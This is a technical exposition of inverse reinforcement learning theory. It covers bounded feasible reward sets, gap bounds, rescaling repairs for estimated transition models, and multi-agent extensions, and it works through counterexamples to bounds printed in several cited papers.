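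Bounding the rewards doesn't reduce the number of dimensions either. The bounded set contains every feasible reward with entries no larger than 1, so it is identical to the cone near the zero reward. In the robot example, both have eight dimensions.

The interval keeps the worst-case loss finite. This matters when an analyst wants to carry the expert's behaviour over to a new environment and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all feasible rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, without a bound on the rewards, every permitted policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so this criterion cannot rank them.

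The robot with the jammed door and the faulty brake has the same problem. Each first action is worse than the other under one of the two rewards compared earlier, and scaling up that reward scales up the loss. Without a limit on the multiplier, the worst-case loss is infinite for both actions and for any random mixture of them. With rewards in $[-1,1]$, every two-stage total lies between −2 and 2, so no loss can exceed 4.

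### From a cone to a polytope

In the earlier example with one state, one stage and two actions, where the expert plays only $a$, the condition $r(a)\ge r(b)$ describes a half-plane. Its intersection with the square is the triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. In general the result is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, because the cone and the cube are each defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

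A polytope has fewer closure properties than a cone. The rewards $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ both lie in the triangle, but their sum $(2,-1)$ does not. The set is still closed under averaging two rewards, which here gives $(1,-0.5)$, and under shrinking a reward towards zero.

The larger change is in the conditions on $V$ and $A$. Requiring the reward from the explicit form to lie in the interval gives two inequalities for each stage, state and action:

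$$-1\;\le\;V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\;\le\;1,$$

in addition to $A_h(s,a)\ge 0$. For the robot this makes 16 inequalities and four sign conditions, where the unbounded problem had only the four sign conditions. Each new inequality ties a value to the values one stage later and, for an unplayed action, to a gap as well.

Suppose we choose $V_2(\text{dock})=1$ and $V_2(\text{yard})=-1$. Staying in the dock at stage 1 then has reward $V_1(\text{dock})-1$, so $V_1(\text{dock})$ must lie between 0 and 2. Going from the dock has an expected next value of $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so its reward is $V_1(\text{dock})+0.6$ minus the gap. If $V_1(\text{dock})=0$, the gap can be anything from 0 to 1.6. If $V_1(\text{dock})=2$, the gap must lie between 1.6 and 3.6. A gap of zero, which the unbounded problem always permits, would then require a reward of 2.6, which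 is outside the interval.

The interval determines which values can occur. Let $D_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')$ be the reward before any penalty. For the expert's actions, $D_h(s,a)$ must lie between −1 and 1, since no penalty is available. For the other actions, it only has to be at least −1, since a penalty can lower the reward but nothing can raise it. If $D_h(s,a)$ is above 1, a penalty of $D_h(s,a)-1$ or slightly more brings the reward back into the interval.

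### Finding the nearest bounded feasible reward

To test whether a given reward belongs to the bounded feasible set, it is enough to check the size of its entries and compute the gaps backwards from the last stage. A harder task is to find the member of the set nearest to some target $g$, which may be infeasible, too large or both. With distance measured by the largest difference in any entry, this is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

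$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s'),\\
& -1\le r_h(s,a)\le 1,\qquad -t\le r_h(s,a)-g_h(s,a)\le t,\\
& A_h(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad V_{H+1}=0,
\end{aligned}$$

for every stage, state and action. The unknowns are $V$, $A$ and $t$, and the first line only abbreviates the reward. The smallest possible $t$ is the distance from the target to the set, so it is zero exactly when the target is a member.

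Metelli and colleagues mention in a footnote that computing the feasible set is a linear feasibility problem, which means finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The program above also has an objective. With 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 20 and a deterministic expert, it has 20,001 unknowns and 98,000 inequalities, but each inequality involves only a few unknowns if each action has few possible next states.

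For example, take the earlier infeasible reward of 1 for staying in the dock plus an extra 1 for staying in the yard at stage 2. In the yard at stage 2, going earns 0 and staying earns 1, but a reward is feasible only if going earns at least as much as staying there. At least one of these two values must therefore change by at least 0.5. Setting both to 0.5 is enough, because the stage 1 gaps are then 1.4 in the dock and 0.4 in the yard. The distance is therefore 0.5.

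If the target is feasible but too large, dividing it by its largest absolute entry $M$ gives a nearest bounded feasible reward, so there is no need to solve the program. The division changes no entry by more than $M-1$, and any reward in the interval must differ from the target by at least $M-1$ at the entry of size $M$. The program is useful for targets that are not feasible, such as a reward that explained the same behaviour under different transition probabilities.

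### How large can the values and gaps be?

From stage $h$ to the end there are $H-h+1$ rewards, each between −1 and 1. The value $V_h(s)$ is the expectation of their sum, and so is $Q_h(s,a)$, except that the first action is fixed. Both therefore lie between $-(H-h+1)$ and $H-h+1$. The gap is the difference between them, which gives

$$|V_h(s)|\le H-h+1,\qquad 0\le A_h(s,a)\le 2(H-h+1).$$

The bound on the gap cannot be lowered in general. In one example, the expert's action in the starting state has reward 1 and leads permanently to a state where every reward is 1, while another action has reward −1 and leads permanently to a state where every reward is −1. The expert then collects $H$ and the other action yields $-H$, so the gap is $2H$.

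Knowing the transitions can tighten the bound. If the expert plays a single action $a^E$ in state $s$, then

$$A_h(s,a)\le 2+(H-h)\,\big\|p_h(\cdot|s,a^E)-p_h(\cdot|s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and is at most 2. The first term is the largest difference in immediate reward, and the second is the largest difference in what follows. For the robot in the dock at stage 1 the norm is 1.6, so the gap is at most 3.6. A reward of 1 for staying in the dock and −1 for everything else reaches this limit.

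Metelli and colleagues state a smaller bound. In both the preprint and the published paper, their version of the explicit form adds that rewards with $|r_h(s,a)|\le 1$ have gaps of at most $H-h+1$. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) uses the same limit for rewards in $[-1,1]$.

One state, one stage and two actions are enough to test the printed bound. Let $r(a_1)=1$ and $r(a_2)=-1$, and let the expert play $a_1$. This reward is feasible and lies in the interval, but the gap of $a_2$ is 2, and the printed bound is 1. The robot's gap of 3.6 also exceeds its printed bound of 2. So does the gap in an appendix example that Metelli and colleagues built for another purpose, which is $2+2\epsilon$ at stage 1 when the horizon is 2.

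The printed bound is correct for rewards in $[0,1]$. Values and $Q$-values then both lie between 0 and $H-h+1$, so they differ by at most $H-h+1$. This agrees with the conversion from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$, which doubles every gap.

### What depends on the missing factor of two?

The main result that uses the bound is a theorem in which Metelli and colleagues limit the Hausdorff distance between the true and the estimated bounded feasible set to $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. The number $\rho$ measures how different the two problems are. It is the maximum, over stages, states and actions, of

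$$(H-h+1)\big(\delta_h(s,a)+\|p_h(\cdot|s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated transition model and $\delta_h(s,a)$ is 1 if the two problems disagree about whether the expert ever plays $a$ in $s$ at stage $h$, and 0 otherwise. In the proof, the bound on the gap multiplies only $\delta$, while the transition term relies on the bound on $V$, which is right. Correcting the proof step by step would double the coefficient of $\delta$.

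The theorem is nevertheless true as printed. If $\delta$ is 1 anywhere, then $\rho$ is at least 1, so the theorem's upper bound on the distance is also at least 1 and holds trivially, since the distance never exceeds 1. If $\delta$ is 0 everywhere, the gaps do not affect the argument. The sample-size theorem in the main text of the same paper assumes that the expert policy is known, so its proof does not contain the $\delta$ term and needs no correction.

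The slip has a more visible effect in Zhao and colleagues' paper. They treat the explicit form as a function that maps pairs $(V,A)$ to rewards, and restrict these pairs to the box $|V_h(s)|\le H-h+1$ and $0\le A_h(s,a)\le H-h+1$. They claim in a lemma that the pairs in this box produce every feasible reward in $[-1,1]$, but the reward $(1,-1)$ is a counterexample. The reward determines the values and the gaps of unplayed actions, so the only pair that produces it has $V=1$ and a gap of 2 for $a_2$, which is outside the box.

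Doubling the limit on the gaps repairs the lemma. It also enlarges the box, so the lemma's range for the rewards becomes $[-4H,4H]$ instead of $[-3H,3H]$. Their error analysis compares the rewards that the true and the estimated problem assign to the same pair. The gap enters this difference only where the two problems disagree about the expert's support, so the larger box at most doubles that part of the error. They give the number of samples only up to constant and logarithmic factors, so that result doesn't change.

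### Why the bounds are not enough

Even the corrected bounds are necessary but not sufficient. With one state and a horizon of 2, the values $V_1=2$ and $V_2=-1$ satisfy them. But the expert then receives 2 in total and −1 at stage 2, so its reward at stage 1 must be 3, which is outside the allowed interval. A penalty can't reduce this reward because penalties don't apply to the expert's own actions.

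With one stage, one state and two actions, exactly half of the box yields rewards inside the interval. The box is the square with $V$ between −1 and 1 and $A$ between 0 and 2. The rewards are $r(a)=V$, which is always in the interval, and $r(b)=V-A$, which is in it exactly when $A\le V+1$. The line $A=V+1$ is a diagonal of the square, so the other half of the pairs fail.

The valid share of the box falls quickly in larger problems. With one state and one action, there are no gaps to choose, but each $V_h$ must be within 1 of $V_{h+1}$, so the valid share is $1/H!$, or about one in 3.6 million when $H=10$.

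We can calculate the share for any deterministic expert. If we compute the rewards backwards from the last stage, each entry adds one new number, a value or a gap, to quantities already chosen, so the map from $(V,A)$ to rewards preserves volume. The valid part of the box therefore has the same volume as the bounded feasible set, while the whole box is $(H!)^{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}$ times as large as the cube of rewards.

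For the robot, this factor is $2^4=16$. Both stage 2 inequalities hold for a quarter of the rewards in the cube, and both stage 1 inequalities hold for about 29.5% of those. The robot's policy is therefore optimal for about 7.4% of all reward functions in $[-1,1]$, slightly more than the average of 6.25% for its 16 deterministic policies. Dividing this 7.4% by the factor of 16 gives 0.46%, so an analyst who drew $V$ and $A$ at random from the box would get a reward inside the interval about once in 217 attempts, although every pair in the box gives a feasible reward.

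## Why can a reward leave the interval when the model is estimated, and how does rescaling repair it?

If we take a pair $(V,A)$ from a reward in $[-1,1]$ and put it into the explicit form with the same transitions, we recover that reward. With estimated transitions, the same pair gives a different reward, which can lie outside the interval. This matters because, to bound the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated feasible sets, we need to match every feasible reward of the true problem with a reward that is feasible for the estimated problem, close to the original and inside the interval.

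### Keeping the values and gaps

Let $r$ be feasible for the true problem, with values $V$ and gaps $A$. The standard construction leaves $V$ and $A$ alone and replaces the transitions $p$ and the expert policy $\pi$ with their estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\pi$:

$$\tilde r_h(s,a)=-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb 1\{\hat\pi_h(a|s)=0\}+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

The explicit form produces only feasible rewards, so $\tilde r$ is feasible for the estimated problem. Subtracting the original reward gives

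$$\tilde r_h(s,a)-r_h(s,a)=A_h(s,a)\big(\mathbb 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}-\mathbb 1\{\hat\pi_h(a|s)=0\}\big)+\sum_{s'}\big(p_h(s'|s,a)-\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\big)V_{h+1}(s').$$

The sum on the right is the error in the expected next value. The term with $A$ comes from errors in estimating which actions the expert plays. If the estimate wrongly includes an action, that action loses its penalty and its reward rises by $A_h(s,a)$. Wrongly leaving out a played action does not change its reward, provided we set $A$ to zero for played actions, as the explicit form allows.

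The error theorems of Metelli et al. (2021) and, for finite horizons, Lindner et al. both use this construction. The finite-horizon theorem bounds the change in each entry by the gap times the error in the expert policy, plus the error in the expected next value. Lindner et al. measure the policy error by $|\pi_h(a|s)-\hat\pi_h(a|s)|$, whereas Metelli et al. (2023) use the difference between the two indicators. The measures agree if both policies are deterministic. Otherwise the indicators are the right choice, because feasibility depends only on the support. Wrongly giving an unplayed action a probability of 0.0001 affects feasibility as much as giving it 0.01.

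Correctly recorded choices never produce this mistake in a state and stage where the analyst has data. But where there are no data, Metelli and colleagues give every action the same estimated probability, so every action counts as played.

### How the reward leaves the interval

The construction fixes the expert's total return. If the estimated model predicts a lower future return, the immediate reward must be larger to keep the total the same.

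Suppose the robot's stage 2 reward is 1 in the dock and −1 in the yard, whatever it does. At stage 1 it gets 1 for going from the yard and 0 for everything else. Going from the yard succeeds with probability 0.8, so the expected reward at stage 2 is $0.8-0.2=0.6$ and the yard's value at stage 1 is 1.6. If the analyst estimates the success rate as 0.7, the expected reward at stage 2 falls to 0.4. To keep the value at 1.6, the reward for going must rise to 1.2.

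Over a longer horizon, the shortfall can be much larger. Metelli and colleagues give an example with two states, two actions and $H=10$. The expert plays $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$. At every stage, the reward is 0 for $a_1$ in either state, −1 for $a_2$ in $s_1$ and 1 for $a_2$ in $s_2$. The next state is $s_2$ with probability 0 from $(s_1,a_1)$, 0.1 from $(s_1,a_2)$, 0.9 from $(s_2,a_1)$ and 1 from $(s_2,a_2)$.

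The expert therefore stays in its current state, earning 0 per stage in $s_1$ and 1 per stage in $s_2$, so $V_h(s_1)=0$ and $V_h(s_2)=H-h+1$. Trying to leave $s_1$ at stage 1 gives an immediate reward of $-1$ and a 10% chance of reaching $s_2$, which is worth 9 at stage 2. The expected return is $-1+0.1\cdot 9=-0.1$, compared with 0 for staying, so the expert policy is optimal, but by a margin of only 0.1 in $s_1$ at stage 1.

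Now let the estimated model be as wrong as possible, with the two successor states swapped everywhere. The table shows the result at stage 1. "Next value" is the expected value of $V_2$ after the action.

| State | Action | Original reward | V | Gap | Next value, true model | Next value, swapped model | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ (expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
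| $s_1$ | $a_2$ | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | −8.2 |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | 0 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| $s_2$ | $a_2$ (expert) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

In the swapped model, $s_1$ leads to $s_2$, so the construction gives the expert's action in $s_1$ a reward of $-9$ to keep the value of $s_1$ at zero. It also keeps the value of $s_2$ fixed, which requires a reward of $10$ for the expert's action there because nothing of value follows. With $n=H-h$ stages remaining after the current one, the four rewards are $-n$, $-1-0.8n$, $0.8n$ and $n+1$. At least one of them is outside the interval at every stage except the last.

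The published paper gives rewards of $1-n$ and $n+2$ for the two unplayed actions because it uses the advantage, which is the gap with its sign reversed, in the formula instead of the gap. With these values, the expert would be suboptimal even at the last stage, where the reward in $s_2$ would be 2 for $a_1$ and only 1 for the expert's action. The preprint of Metelli and colleagues has different errors, giving $-1+0.8n$ for $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $n$ for $a_2$ in $s_2$. Neither set of errors affects the conclusion, because the reward of $-n$ for the expert's action in $s_1$ is correct in both versions and lies outside the interval when $n$ is at least 2.

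### Dividing by one number

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute change in any entry:

$$\varepsilon=\max_{s,a,h}|\tilde r_h(s,a)-r_h(s,a)|,\qquad \hat r_h(s,a)=\frac{\tilde r_h(s,a)}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The repair by Metelli and colleagues is to use $\hat r$ as the partner of $r$. This divides both $V$ and $A$ by $1+\varepsilon$, so the gaps remain non-negative and $\hat r$ is still feasible for the estimated problem. It also lies in the interval, because each original entry is at most 1 in absolute value and has changed by at most $\varepsilon$:

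$$|\tilde r_h(s,a)|\le|r_h(s,a)|+|\tilde r_h(s,a)-r_h(s,a)|\le 1+\varepsilon.$$

The distance between $r$ and $\hat r$ follows by putting both over the same denominator. Leaving out the arguments,

$$|r-\hat r|=\frac{|(1+\varepsilon)r-\tilde r|}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{|r-\tilde r|+\varepsilon|r|}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

One of the two $\varepsilon$ in the numerator accounts for the change caused by the new model, and the other for shrinking the reward. In the example with ten stages, $\varepsilon=9$, so the repair divides every reward by 10. The rewards at stage 1 become −0.9, −0.82, 0.72 and 1. The largest difference from the original reward is 0.9, half the guaranteed maximum of $18/10=1.8$.

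All reward entries must be divided by the same number, because separate divisors can change which action is best. Suppose $H=2$ and the final reward is 1 in a good state and −1 in a bad one. The expert's first action has an immediate reward of 0.5 and always leads to the good state. An alternative action has an immediate reward of 1 and leads there with probability 0.7. The expected totals are 1.5 for the expert's action and 1.4 for the alternative. If both actions lead to the good state half the time under the estimated model, the expected final reward is 0 after either, so the construction preserves the totals by raising the immediate rewards to 1.5 and 1.4. These entries have changed by 1 and 0.4. Dividing each by one plus its own change would give 0.75 for the expert's action and 1 for the alternative, which would reverse their order. Dividing both by 2 gives 0.75 and 0.7, which preserves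 it.

The paper's formula for $\varepsilon$ also needs a correction, because both versions have a minus sign in front of the term with $A$ where the subtraction above gives a plus. This matters only if an error about the expert and an error in the transitions affect the same entry. Suppose again that $H=2$, and that the expert's first action has reward 1 and leads to a good state worth 1. Another action has reward −1 and leads to the same state, so its gap is 2. Now suppose we wrongly estimate that the expert also plays this second action and that it leads to a bad state worth −1. Its reward rises by 4, from −1 to 3. With the minus sign, the two errors cancel to $-2+2=0$, so the reward would not be rescaled and would stay at 3. Defining $\varepsilon$ as the largest actual change, as above, avoids the problem.

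### From single rewards to whole sets

We can now prove the continuity theorem of Metelli and colleagues in a few lines. It bounds the Hausdorff distance by $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest value of $H-h+1$ times the combined error in the expert's support and the transitions.

As noted earlier, the theorem holds trivially if the two problems disagree about the expert's support anywhere. If they agree, only the transition error remains. Values at stage $h+1$ are at most $H-h$ in absolute value, so

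$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(p_h(s'|s,a)-\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\big)V_{h+1}(s')\Big|\le (H-h)\,\|p_h(\cdot|s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\le\rho.$$

Hence $\varepsilon\le\rho$ for every reward in the true bounded feasible set. Because $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ increases with $\varepsilon$, the estimated set contains a reward within $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ of each of these rewards. Swapping the true and estimated problems leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so the true set also contains a reward within this distance of each reward in the estimated set.

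Since $2\rho/(1+\rho)\le 2\rho$, the distance between the sets is at most twice the distance between the problems, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Without some form of continuity, the sets could stay a fixed distance apart however accurate the estimate became. This happens for some narrower classes of rewards, such as those that depend only on the state.

The theorem's bound is informative only if $\rho<1$, which requires transition errors at stage 1 to be below $1/H$. If the analyst estimates the robot's success rate as 0.7 and knows the expert policy, the estimated and true transition probabilities differ by 0.2 in total, so $\rho=0.4$ and the bound is about 0.57. Replacing 0.8 with 0.7 in the robot's four inequalities shows that the actual Hausdorff distance is 0.1. A worst case is a reward of 1 in the dock and −1 in the yard at stage 2, with −0.8 for staying in the dock at stage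 1 and 0.8 for leaving it. Under the true model, staying and leaving are both worth 0.2. Under the estimated model, leaving is worth 0.4, and the smallest correction that restores the tie raises the reward for staying by 0.1 and lowers the reward for leaving by 0.1.

If $\hat r$ is close to $r$, that also limits how much a policy can lose. If every entry of $\hat r$ is within $\eta$ of $r$, any fixed policy's totals under the two rewards differ by at most $H\eta$. Using $\hat r$ can overrate one policy by that much and underrate another by as much, so a policy that is optimal under $\hat r$ loses at most $2H\eta$ under $r$. Metelli and colleagues prove this for two policies acting in the same environment. Lindner and colleagues refine the bound by weighting the error in each entry by the difference between how often the two policies use that action in that state and stage, so errors in places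 that neither policy reaches have no effect.

### How much of the bound is real?

The distance from a reward to its partner is only an upper bound on the reward's distance to the estimated set, because the set may contain a closer reward. We can compute the true distance in a small example.

Let $H=2$. From the starting state, each of two actions leads to a good state with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a bad one. Both actions have reward 0. The final reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, regardless of the action taken there. The expert plays $a_1$, which is optimal because the two actions have equal expected return. The estimated model has the same transitions except that $a_2$ reaches the good state with probability $1/2+e$, so under this model the expected return of $a_2$ is higher by $2e$.

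Suppose we may change each entry by at most $t$. We can raise the reward of $a_1$ by $t$, lower that of $a_2$ by $t$, and bring the two final rewards together so that they differ by $2-2t$ instead of 2. The expert is then optimal in the estimated model if

$$2t\ge e(2-2t),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t\ge\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

The distance is therefore exactly $e/(1+e)$. For comparison, keeping $V$ and $A$ lowers only the reward of $a_2$, by $2e$, so $\varepsilon=2e$. The rescaled reward is then at distance $2e/(1+2e)$ from the original, and the general guarantee is a distance of at most $4e/(1+2e)$. With $e=0.1$, the exact distance is about 0.09, the distance after rescaling is about 0.17, and the guaranteed bound is about 0.33.

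A bad guarantee for one reward need not be a bad guarantee in general. Change the example so that both first actions pay 1 and the estimate also lowers the chance of reaching the good state after $a_1$ to $1/2-e$. The error $\varepsilon$ is still $2e$, but $a_2$ now looks better by $4e$, and the reward of $a_1$ is already at its maximum. Only lowering the reward of $a_2$ and bringing the final rewards together can help, so the condition becomes

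$$t\ge 2e(2-2t),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t\ge\frac{4e}{1+4e}.$$

With $e=0.01$, the true distance is 0.0385 and the guarantee is 0.0392, so the factor of two in $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ is necessary when errors are small. The factor comes from restricting rewards to the interval. If rewards above 1 were allowed, we could also raise the reward of $a_1$, and the distance would be $2e/(1+2e)$, or about 0.0196.

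The step from $\varepsilon$ to $\rho$ loosens the bound more. In the last example $\rho=4e$, so the theorem gives $8e/(1+4e)$, exactly twice the true distance of this reward. The definition of $\rho$ multiplies transition errors by $H-h+1$, although the value of the next state is at most $H-h$. With two stages this doubles the error at stage 1, but with a hundred it would add only about 1% there. The definition also includes errors in the transitions after the last action, which have no effect on any feasible set.

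### Where rescaling does badly

The example with the swapped states shows how far the repaired reward can be from the best choice. In the swapped model, an expert following the same policy alternates between the two states and earns 1 every second stage. The values of the two states never differ by more than 1, and any other action earns at least 0.9 less under the original reward. The original reward is therefore already feasible for the swapped model, so its distance to the estimated set is zero, but the repaired reward is 0.9 away from the original.

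The construction misses this because it keeps the old values, which the definition of the Hausdorff distance does not require. Under the original reward, the value of $s_1$ at stage 1 is 0 in the true model and 5 in the swapped one, and the 5 does not need to be changed back to 0.

For large errors the guarantee also becomes useless. If $\varepsilon>1$, it exceeds 1, and the zero reward is never further away than that.

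Another drawback is that using one divisor for all stages shrinks rewards that need no repair. Nothing follows stage 10, so the change of model has no effect there and $\tilde r$ equals the original reward. The repair still divides that stage's rewards of −1 and 1 by 10 because of errors at stage 1, which reduces the gaps there from 1 to 0.1. The expert remains optimal, but the smaller gaps are a problem for an analyst who requires a minimum gap.

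An analyst usually cannot carry out this rescaling, because $\varepsilon$ depends on the unknown true transitions, but the lemma still proves that a nearby reward exists. If both models are known, for example because they are two versions of a simulator, the linear program described earlier finds a nearest reward, which is at least as close as the rescaled one.

### Several agents in equilibrium

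The same repair works when several agents act at once. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies Markov games, in which the next state depends on the actions of all players. Each player $i$ has a separate reward function $R^i(s,\mathbf a)$, where $\mathbf a$ is the joint action, the list of everyone's actions. The game never ends and has a discount factor $\gamma<1$. The observer sees a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Rewards are feasible if they make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium from every state.

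If each player plays a single action in each state, the explicit form becomes

$$R^i(s,\mathbf a)=V^i(s)-A^i(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\mathbf a)\,V^i(s'),$$

where $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The gap $A^i(s,\mathbf a)$ is zero if everyone follows the equilibrium and non-negative if only player $i$ deviates. If another player deviates, it can have any sign, because the equilibrium condition compares player $i$'s options only while the others keep to their policies.

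One observation of each player in each state reveals such an equilibrium completely, so only the transitions remain uncertain. Keeping $V^i$ and $A^i$ and inserting the estimated transitions can again push a reward out of its interval, here $[-R_{\max},R_{\max}]$. Freihaut and Ramponi adopt the remedy from the single-agent case. With $\varepsilon^i$ as the largest change in any entry of player $i$'s reward, multiplying the whole new reward by $R_{\max}/(R_{\max}+\varepsilon^i)$ brings it back into the interval, at a distance of at most

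$$\frac{2\varepsilon^iR_{\max}}{R_{\max}+\varepsilon^i}\le 2\varepsilon^i$$

from the original. Different players can have different factors, since player $i$'s equilibrium condition involves only $R^i$. Within one player's reward the factor must be the same everywhere, as in the single-agent case.

A feasible reward is less useful in a game, however, because a game can have several equilibria with different values, whereas a single agent's optimal policies for a given reward all have the same value. Freihaut and Ramponi use the Stag Hunt to illustrate this. In this game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose both get 3 if they both hunt stag, 1 if they both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. An observer who sees both hunting stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone.

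Their example of another feasible reward gives each hunter 2 if both hunt stag and −10 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter −1. Dividing by 10 puts these numbers in $[-1,1]$ without changing any equilibrium. But this reward also makes it an equilibrium for one player to hunt stag and the other hare. The hare hunter would get 2 either way, and the stag hunter would fall from −1 to −10 by switching. In the original game, these choices give both players 0, and the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching to stag.

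In a Markov game, such losses can add up over time. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which a policy learned from a feasible reward leaves some player with a possible gain of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest order that bounded rewards permit. This happens even if the observer knows the transitions and the observed equilibrium exactly. A stricter test would require a reward to support every equilibrium of the original game, but the observer has seen only one, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one is intractable in general.

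## What can be used in place of rescaling?

Rescaling shrinks every entry of a reward, even if only one is too large. Alternatives limit something besides the entries, or drop the limit and measure error differently. Some select a single reward, so there is no set of rewards to keep within an interval.

A problem with one decision is enough to compare them. At stage 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. It then lands in a good or a bad state, takes the only action available there, and the episode ends. Action $a$ leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.5. The expert plays $a$. The reward is −1 in the bad state and 1 everywhere else. The analyst's model is correct except that it has $a$ leading to the good state with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9.

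| Entry | Reward | V | Gap | Next value, true model | Next value, estimated model | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (expert) | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| good state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bad state | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Keeping the values and gaps raises the reward of $a$ to 1.4, and rescaling then divides all four rewards by 1.4. Below, brackets list the rewards of $a$, $b$, the good state and the bad state, in that order, so the original reward is $(1,1,1,-1)$.

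### Bounding the values and gaps

Zhao and colleagues limit $V$ and $A$ and don't limit the reward directly. The explicit form turns each pair $(V,A)$ into a reward, and they call this function a reward mapping, written $\mathscr R$ for the true problem and $\hat{\mathscr R}$ for the estimated one. The permitted pairs form the box described earlier, here with the corrected limit of $2(H-h+1)$ on the gaps.

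Write $\mathcal R_B$ for the feasible rewards with no entry larger than $B$ in absolute value. The inclusion result is then

$$\mathcal R_1\;\subseteq\;\mathscr R(\text{box})\;\subseteq\;\mathcal R_{4H}.$$

The first inclusion holds because every reward in $\mathcal R_1$ has values and gaps inside the box, and the mapping turns them back into that reward. For the second, we add the largest possible sizes of the three terms in the explicit form:

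$$|r_h(s,a)|\le \underbrace{(H-h+1)}_{V_h}+\underbrace{(H-h)}_{V_{h+1}}+\underbrace{2(H-h+1)}_{A_h}=4(H-h)+3\le 4H-1.$$

With the smaller gap limit printed in the paper, the same sum is at most $3H-1$, which explains the paper's range of $[-3H,3H]$. A penalty can only lower a reward, so no reward from the box exceeds $2H-1$. In the example, where $H=2$, the rewards run from −7 to 3.

This lets $V$ and $A$ vary independently again. Every pair in the box is allowed, whatever the transitions are, and a new reward of 1.4 does not have to be corrected. But the set also contains many rewards that the interval would exclude, as in the robot's box.

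Zhao and colleagues also change what they compare. For any distance $d$ between two rewards, they define the distance between two mappings as

$$D(\mathscr R,\hat{\mathscr R})=\sup_{(V,A)}\,d\big(\mathscr R(V,A),\hat{\mathscr R}(V,A)\big).$$

$D$ is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of rewards. Any reward in the true set is produced by some pair $(V,A)$, and the estimated mapping turns the same pair into a member of the estimated set at a distance of at most $D$ from that reward. The nearest member of the estimated set is therefore also within $D$. The same argument works in the other direction, so $D$ bounds both halves of the Hausdorff distance.

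The inequality can be strict, because the Hausdorff distance compares each reward with the nearest one in the other set, while $D$ compares it with the one the other mapping gives at the same $(V,A)$. In the example, $(1,1,1,-1)$ is also feasible for the estimated problem, since $a$ still reaches the good state more often than $b$. Its values and gaps in that problem also lie in the box, so its distance to the estimated set is zero. But at the same pair $(V,A)$ the estimated mapping gives $(1.4,1,1,-1)$, which is 0.4 away in the maximum norm.

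Over the whole box, $D$ is 0.4 and the Hausdorff distance is about 0.31. The hardest reward to match has $V_1=2$, with −1 in the good state and 1 in the bad one, so the reward of $a$ is 2.8. In the estimated problem its $V_1$ would be 2.4, which is outside the box. Lowering the rewards of $a$ and of the bad state by 0.31 each brings $V_1$ back to 2.

The stricter comparison matches each true reward to a specific estimated one, so an analyst with a particular $V$ and $A$ in mind can compute the estimate directly, without searching for a neighbour. Zhao and colleagues also allow a smaller set of $(V, A)$ pairs than the full box, for an analyst interested in only some of them. They also show that the criterion Lindner and colleagues used can miss real differences, since some pairs of problems are at distance 0 under that criterion but at distance 1 under their own.

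They define $d$ by how much the value function of a policy $\pi$ changes when one reward replaces the other. They average the absolute change over the states that $\pi$ visits at each stage, then take the largest of these averages. In the example, $(1,1,1,-1)$ and $(1.4,1,1,-1)$ differ by 0.4 for the expert policy and by 0 for a policy that plays $b$. Errors in states that $\pi$ never visits don't affect $d$, which suits data from recorded runs.

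Even if this distance is small for one policy, the estimated reward may be unsafe for training. If the estimate is much too high for an action that the policy rarely takes, the trained agent may choose that action. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract a further term from each estimated reward, larger where there are fewer data, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the true reward. Suppose that, after this subtraction, the two rewards are within $\epsilon$ for some policy that is within $\bar\epsilon$ of optimal under the true reward. They prove that any policy within $\epsilon'$ of optimal under the estimated reward then loses at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'+2\bar\epsilon$ under the true one.

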